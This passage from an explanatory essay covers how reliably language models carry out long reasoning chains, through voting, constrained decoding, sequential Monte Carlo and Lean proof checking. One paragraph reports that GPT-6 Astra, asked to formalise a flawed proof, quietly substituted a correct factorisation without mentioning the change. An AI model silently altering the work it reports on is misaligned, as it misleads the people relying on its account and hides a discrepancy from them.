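If each step has probability e of introducing an error and a nonzero probability r of repairing one, the probability of success levels off at r/(e + r) instead of falling to zero. LeCun's slide cites *Faith and Fate* for support, but in that paper Dziri and colleagues prove an upper bound of the same form. If the chance of recovery is at most c per step, long-run success is at most c/(c + e), which is zero only if c is zero.

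Voting lowers the error rate itself. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, ask a model for the same step again and again until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is independently right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

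For p = 0.999, requiring a lead of two votes reduces errors from one in a thousand to about one in a million, and a lead of three reduces them to about one in a billion. If p is below one half, voting increases errors. At p = 0.4, the right answer is the first to reach a lead of three only 23% of the time.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing any disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks has 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length without making any single move much harder.

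In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but its accuracy was close to zero with eight, which takes 255. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Claude made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, so its mistakes did not come at a steady rate.

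In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, Lawsen (2025) objected that some instances of another puzzle, River Crossing, were impossible, because six or more pairs of people cannot cross under its rules in a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these instances but pointed out that models mostly failed with three pairs, a case that takes only 11 moves.

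Lawsen also blamed limits on output. He acknowledged that the limit cannot directly explain a collapse at eight disks, because at ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for about 12 disks. Lawsen suggested that models stop early to avoid very long answers. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move came around move 40, long before the models reached the output limit.

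In a small number of trials, Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and their answers were nearly always correct. This shows that the models can express the algorithm as code, but not that they can carry out its 32,767 moves themselves.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that output limits could not matter. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. The objection that some River Crossing puzzles were impossible was correct. In solvable versions, the model managed 100 pairs with a boat for four but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three, so length was not the only source of difficulty.

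### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested execution with a task that required almost nothing else. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models got the first turn right nearly every time. Without reasoning, even the best model in this test, Qwen3 with 32 billion weights, kept the total correct for 15 turns less than half the time.

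The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. The more of these answers were wrong, the worse the models did at turn 100. This was true even of models with over 200 billion weights, which were nearly perfect when all the earlier answers were right. This is probably because next-token training teaches a model to continue a text in the way it began.

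*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) uses a simple model, not fitted to data, to illustrate how quickly the error rate could rise if earlier errors make later ones more likely. If the rate starts at 0.1% and grows by 1% per step, it reaches 0.27% at step 100 and 14% at step 500.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct result instead of a plausible continuation. Their context also omits their reasoning from earlier turns, which may help.

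With reasoning, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432. If the error rate were constant and errors could not be repaired, GPT-5 would make about one error per 10,000 numbers. Sinha and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from LeCun's formula. If e is the error rate per step, success drops to 50% after about 0.69/e steps, so cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% allows ten times as many steps.

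### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The solution took 1,048,575 moves and contained no mistakes. For each move, an ordinary program gave the model the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and prompted it for the next move and the resulting position. The program repeated the prompt and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. It threw out answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers tend to be wrong.

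The model did not have to find the strategy or remember the earlier moves, so this tested a system rather than a model writing one long text. But an autoregressive model produced every move, and the model itself had none of the redesign that LeCun called for.

Voting at every step works much better than voting on whole solutions, because two long solutions rarely agree in every detail. Sinha and colleagues found that voting on final answers helped only a little.

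The method depends on errors being mostly random. In two separate runs on 10,000 sampled steps, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same step wrong both times. In the full solution, one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that errors are not random in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces have to change places by sliding and jumping. OpenAI's o4-mini got most moves right almost every time, but it got a few hard moves wrong more than half the time, and voting over more of its answers only reinforced those mistakes.

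Their method asks for more help only when the votes disagree. The model then writes out the next eight moves, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and these longer answers vote too. Looking ahead can expose a move that leads to trouble. The table shows how often o4-mini solved the whole puzzle:

| Pieces on each side | Moves | One answer per move | Voting | Voting and looking ahead |
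|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |

Different models found different moves hard, so combining models might also help.

### Measurements on newer models

Models from 2026 still succeed less often on longer tasks. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of operating a computer, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models program 3D scenes in which one event causes the next. GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences, but the drop was much smaller when the model worked inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

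Longer tasks can also be harder in other ways. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, therefore distinguish a task's work, the number of operations it needs, from its depth, the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the model has to read one result before choosing the next command. In four artificially generated datasets, 94% of the solved tasks needed at most three turns.

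None of six current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed half of a set of 105 deeper tasks, each divided into segments. A run ended at the first failed segment, so a model could not go back and repair it. Under such a rule, a model with an 88% chance of passing each segment would complete about 46% of six-segment tasks, and a model with a 74% chance would complete about 16%.

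### How long a derivation can be

For a model that makes one random error per thousand steps, the formulas give these lengths:

| Method | Steps with an even chance of no error | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | about 690 | Nothing further |
| A checker catches 99% of wrong steps, and the model tries again | about 69,000 | A later attempt succeeds |
| Voting with a lead of two | about 690,000 | Errors differ between attempts |
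| Voting with a lead of three | about 690 million | Errors differ between attempts |

If the model also repairs errors at least as readily as it makes them (r ≥ e), the chance of being on track never drops below one half, however long the derivation is. But an agent may act on an error before noticing it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which only two changed anything outside the agent, and one of those two was a message to the wrong person.

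These lengths assume that all steps are about equally hard. If the model usually gets one step wrong in the same way, a derivation that relies on voting can fail there. A checker that catches every wrong step, as a formal proof checker does for the rules it covers, lets the model retry until it gets the step right. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 20 chance of being right, the model will need 20 attempts on average.

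## Enforcing rules from outside the model

A checker can block wrong steps before the model writes them, as well as reject them afterward. In constrained decoding, an ordinary program reads the text so far, works out which tokens the rule still allows, and removes all others from the model's choices. This can guarantee that the output follows a rule that the model alone would only usually follow.

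### Masking forbidden tokens

Suppose the pump runs, the valve is open, and a model has to list everything that follows from the five tank rules. To keep the example short, let each statement be a single token. The model gives "water flows" a probability of 0.5, "the float rises" 0.3, "the drain is shut" 0.1 and "the siren sounds" 0.1. The program then does this:

1. It finds the rules whose premises are all known and whose conclusions are not. These are rules 1 and 3, so it allows "water flows" and "the drain is shut".
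2. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a probability of exactly zero. The two allowed tokens now have probabilities of 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 and 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17.
3. The decoding method picks one of them, say "water flows". The program adds it to the known facts and starts again.
4. The program allows the end marker only when no rule has anything new to add.

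The model can't write that the siren sounds, because "the alarm is armed" never becomes a known fact. It also can't stop until it has written that the float rises.

Most applications enforce simpler rules about form, such as the syntax of JSON, a common data format with nested brackets. A finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states, can check flat patterns, but checking nested brackets requires a grammar and a stack, a memory that records which brackets are still open. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) uses a parser that reads the unfinished text and returns the allowed next tokens. The method works with both greedy decoding and sampling but requires access to the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

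*Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) gives a short proof that, with masking, every text that reaches the end marker obeys the grammar. The program allows a token only if it leaves at least one way to complete the text correctly, and it allows the end marker only when the text is complete under the grammar.

But a model may run out of tokens before it completes the text, for example by opening one legal bracket after another. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that, to their knowledge, none of the common tools prevents this, including the one behind OpenAI's programming interface. Their method works backwards from the last position to compute which automaton states can still reach a valid ending in the remaining tokens. With two brackets open and two tokens left, it allows only closing brackets.

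### How masking distorts the probabilities

Masking makes the output valid, but it also changes how likely the valid outputs are relative to each other. Take the earlier formula with three conditions, whose only solutions are 010, 011 and 101, and a model that picks each digit at random:

| Assignment | Without a mask | With a mask | Model's own distribution, given that the text is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
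| 010 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 011 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 101 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| The five wrong ones together | 5/8 | 0 | 0 |

The mask allows both 0 and 1 as the first digit, since each can lead to a solution, so half of all texts begin with 1. Only one solution begins with 1, so that solution makes up half of all texts.

The last column is the exact target, which a model would reach by choosing each token with a probability proportional to

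p(token | text so far) × P(the finished text obeys the rule | text so far, token)

For the first digit, 0 gets 1/2 × 2/4 = 1/4 and 1 gets 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. After rescaling, these become 2/3 and 1/3. Masking in effect replaces the second factor with 1 whenever it is above zero. That factor is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible continuation.

The distortion can be much larger than in this example. In one by Alpay and Senturk, the only valid texts are "a" and "ba". The model starts with "b" 40% of the time but then continues correctly only 1% of the time. After "a", it stops correctly 10% of the time. With masking, 40% of texts are "ba", compared with 6.25% in the exact target, which is the model's original distribution restricted to valid texts.

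*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) explains that the exact target is the right one because it preserves the ratios between the probabilities of valid texts. Suppose a model assigns 100 times more probability to the sentence that potatoes were first cultivated in South America than to the same sentence about Africa. If both sentences obey the rule, the exact target keeps that ratio at 100, while masking can change it. The paper also gives an example of masking acting too late. If a rule bans the word "malaria", the exact target makes a sentence opening like "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" less likely from the start. A mask lets the model write the whole opening and then forces it to choose a word other than "malaria".

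The mask changes the model's distribution more when the allowed tokens had less probability. If their total probability is α, the divergence of the masked distribution from the original is log(1/α), as *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) points out. In the first step of the tank example, α was 0.6 and the divergence was about 0.5. With α = 0.01, it would be 4.6. The paper proposes letting the model write an unconstrained draft first and applying the mask only to the final version. With the draft in its context, the model tends to give more probability to tokens that the mask allows.

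A mask can also enforce the wrong rule. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) argues that masking harms generated programs when the programs the mask allows differ from those the user wants or those the model tends to write.

### Estimating whether the rule can still be met

One approximation replaces the language model with a simpler model in the second factor only. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) uses a hidden Markov model trained on text from GPT-2. A hidden Markov model moves at random among a fixed number of hidden states and emits one token from each. Its future depends only on its current state, so a program can add up the probabilities of all continuations without listing them.

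Their rules required certain keywords to appear. If a sentence must contain "winter", a mask that only checks whether this is still possible lets the model write anything until the last moment and then forces the word in. Well before that point, the hidden Markov model's estimate favours tokens that lead naturally to "winter".

If a token makes the rule impossible to satisfy, the hidden Markov model's estimate is exactly zero, so a crude model can make the text worse but never invalid. Zhang and colleagues report that every text satisfied its rule. The same hidden Markov model works for new keywords without further training. The formula assumes that whatever makes the language model's text better than the hidden Markov model's is unrelated to whether the keywords will appear. This assumption fails if the language model has learned to use keywords from its prompt, so in that case Zhang and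 colleagues average the two models' predictions instead.

Later work extended the method to any finite automaton. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, July 2026) extended it to nested structures such as those of programming languages. A finite automaton needs a separate state for every possible stack of open brackets, and with two kinds of brackets there are already about a million stacks of height 20. The new method avoids this by splitting the problem into closing the innermost bracket in some number of the remaining tokens and closing the others in the tokens left. It stores the probabilities for single brackets and combines them, so the computation grows only polynomially with length.

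On small random hidden Markov models and texts of up to ten tokens, the method's results exactly matched a count of every possible text. The method still has to handle the tokens of real language models, which often don't line up with the units of a grammar. An experiment by Scribner and colleagues shows why such a method is needed. They asked four open models, the largest with 1.6 trillion weights, to write a short, correctly nested sequence of two kinds of brackets. All four did worse with angle or curly brackets than with the more common round and square ones, although the nesting rule is the same.

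All of these methods need a rule that can be stated precisely in code. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) notes that they are hard to extend to properties such as style or safety, which have no simple logical definition.

### Correcting with many drafts

*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) proposes steering language models with sequential Monte Carlo, which corrects the distortion by writing many drafts in parallel. Each draft has a weight, and a mask limits which tokens can be added to it. At every step, the program multiplies a draft's weight by α, the total probability of the tokens that the mask allowed. From time to time, it discards drafts with low weights and copies those with high weights.

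The three-digit example shows why this works. Out of 400 masked drafts, about 100 will be 010, 100 will be 011 and 200 will be 101. The mask removed half the probability at one step for 010 and 011 and at two steps for 101, so their weights are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. Multiplying each count by its weight gives about 50 for each assignment, which matches their equal probabilities in the target. With only a few drafts, the correction is approximate.

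*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) also weights drafts using checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as running unfinished code on a test case. On four tasks, including writing database queries and Python code, small models using this method did better than models more than eight times their size. Dang and colleagues combined the method with a hidden Markov model and needed far fewer drafts.

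### Sampling until the text is valid

The simplest way to match the target distribution exactly is to let the model write freely, discard every text that breaks the rule and keep the first one that doesn't. This can take many attempts. Kim and colleagues asked Gemma 2B for 30-token texts that contain the word "amazing". Only 0.23% did, so each valid text took about 435 attempts.

They therefore trained a second model to imitate the target and sampled from that until a text passed the check. The acceptance rate rose to 41.6%, or about 2.4 attempts per text. The check still guarantees the rule, however badly the training goes. If g is the target, a′ the trained model and g′ the output after rejection, then

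KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) − log(acceptance rate)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Neither term on the right can be negative, so training that lowers the left side limits both the distortion and the number of attempts. Simply asking for the word "amazing" in the prompt also raised the acceptance rate, but the texts became more alike and tended to use the word near the beginning.

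Training alone can't replace the check, because the softmax still gives every token some probability. Kim and colleagues also adapted the proof by Lin and colleagues to show that, if P ≠ NP, some targets have no autoregressive model that computes each step in polynomial time, even when the original model and the check are both fast.

### Penalties during training

In *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023) tried to build the rule into the model's weights. An obvious penalty is −log P(rule), where P(rule) is the probability that the model's output obeys the rule, but this is intractable to compute for an autoregressive model, so they approximate it. They draw a text from the model and compute how probable each alternative token would be at each position if the rest of the text stayed the same. They treat these changes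 as independent, which lets them compute the probability that the altered text obeys the rule, and they penalise the model if that probability is low.

The models became better at Sudoku and at finding shortest paths on a map. A penalty on a list of toxic words also made a language model's text much less toxic, with little loss of fluency. This training makes models more reliable, but like any other training, it doesn't guarantee that they follow the rules. *GrammarRL* (2026) combines training with a guarantee by using reinforcement learning while a mask is on, so the model learns to write well within the grammar and the mask still enforces it.

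| Method | Can a finished text break the rule? | Does it match the exact target? |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | No | No |
| Masking with a hidden Markov model | No | Approximately |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | No | More closely with more drafts |
| Rejection from the original model | No | Exactly |
| Rejection from a trained model | No | Approximately |
| Training penalty | Yes | No |

### Solvers and proof checkers

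Some rules are easier to check on a finished answer. In 2024 the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a loop for planning problems in which a language model suggests a plan and separate programs test it. If it fails, the model tries again with the programs' criticism in its prompt. They argued that language models cannot reliably plan or check plans by themselves, but are useful as a source of ideas. If the tests are correct, every plan the loop accepts is correct, but the model may never suggest a plan that works.

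A model can also leave all the reasoning to another program. It translates the tank puzzle into a logical formula, adds "the float does not rise" and passes the result to a SAT solver, which searches for an assignment of truth values that makes the formula true. If the solver proves that none exists, the rules imply that the float rises. But nothing guarantees that the translation is correct. If the model leaves "the alarm is armed" out of rule 5, the solver will correctly derive from the wrong rules that the siren sounds.

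Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013, checks proofs in much richer mathematics. Lean treats a rule as a function that turns proofs of its premises into a proof of its conclusion. The proof that the float rises is then a single expression:

`rule4 (rule2 (rule1 pump valve)) (rule3 valve)`

Lean accepts it because every function receives proofs of exactly the statements it requires. Lean would reject any use of rule 5 without a proof that the alarm is armed.

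Until recently, teams of volunteers spent long periods translating a single important proof into Lean. AI now writes the Lean code, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), and Anthropic's complete formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem "hardly caused a stir". OpenAI took 17 hours to formalise and check its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) says the cost has fallen by four orders of magnitude and predicts that people will use formal proofs for more ordinary rules, for example to show that a set of security policies is consistent.

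In the largest case so far, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026 that solve 372 open problems, some of them with Lean proofs. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), the AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. Such a failure rate is tolerable when a proof checker rejects the failed attempts.

### What a proof checker certifies

Lean checks only the statement written in Lean, so if a person or an AI encodes a theorem incorrectly, Lean verifies a different theorem. Bill Gasarch writes in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that this is the problem, rather than bugs in Lean, although he expects people to find some bugs.

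After OpenAI announced its algorithm for 3-SAT, Szeider compared the Lean statement with the claim. The statement correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker bound on the running time than the paper's. The weaker bound is still subexponential, so the Lean proof is enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, though it doesn't certify the exact running time in the paper.

A correctly encoded statement may still be narrower than readers assume. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* explains that OpenAI proved statements C and D of the official prize problem, which allow an outside force to act on the fluid. OpenAI's fluid starts at rest and would stay at rest without such a force, so the proof settles the official problem but not whether a fluid can develop a singularity on its own.

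The written proof can also differ from the one that Lean checked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, with a proof that used the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked for the same argument in Lean. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted this proof, but that did not confirm the written one, which was still wrong.

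Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean result needs m + 5. They accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, and they don't say that the written proof is wrong. Their objection matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the paper or reuse its lemmas, but not much to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true.

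*FaithSieve* (2026), a method for grading written proofs, counts a Lean proof of an individual step as evidence only if the Lean statement matches the claim in that step. Lean can't check whether the two match, so someone still has to judge that.

### What counts as the system

If a program prevents a model from ever breaking a rule, whether the model itself enforces the rule is partly a question of definition. A model with a mask is still autoregressive, so the claim that no autoregressive model can guarantee a logical rule holds only for models that sample from a plain softmax.

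Replacing the model with random choices shows what each part contributes. In the tank example, a random choice among the allowed tokens would still produce a correct derivation every time, because the masking program does all the forward chaining and the model only chooses the order of the lines. In AI mathematics, random text would practically never contain a proof of a hard theorem, so the model has to find the proof before Lean can guarantee that it is correct. Kambhampati is right that the guarantee comes from the checker in both cases, but this reveals little about how much reasoning the model did to find the answer.

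*Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) treats the model and its surrounding program, or harness, as a single learning system. In the harness they favour, the long input stays outside the model's context. The model writes short programs that split the input into pieces, call the model separately on each piece and combine the answers. Even when a task is far longer than any in training, each call handles a short problem similar to those in training.

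They trained a model with 30 billion weights on short tasks and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. With this harness, scores on the long tasks rose along with scores on the short ones. Without a harness, the same model learned the short tasks, often faster, but improved less on the long ones. A harness that only ran code also did well when a short program could solve the whole task, but the separate calls were essential when the task required judging each item, such as sorting thousands of questions by topic. The skill also carried over to new subjects, for example from matching texts by writing style to matching mathematics problems.

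This is evidence that the model can recombine familiar parts, an ability Willkomm and colleagues found missing in a small network. The model contributed more here than in the million-move Tower of Hanoi solution, because it learned to divide the task itself instead of relying on a program people had written to do so. The harness improves reliability but doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If one call puts a question under the wrong topic, the error goes into the final count unless a separate program catches it.
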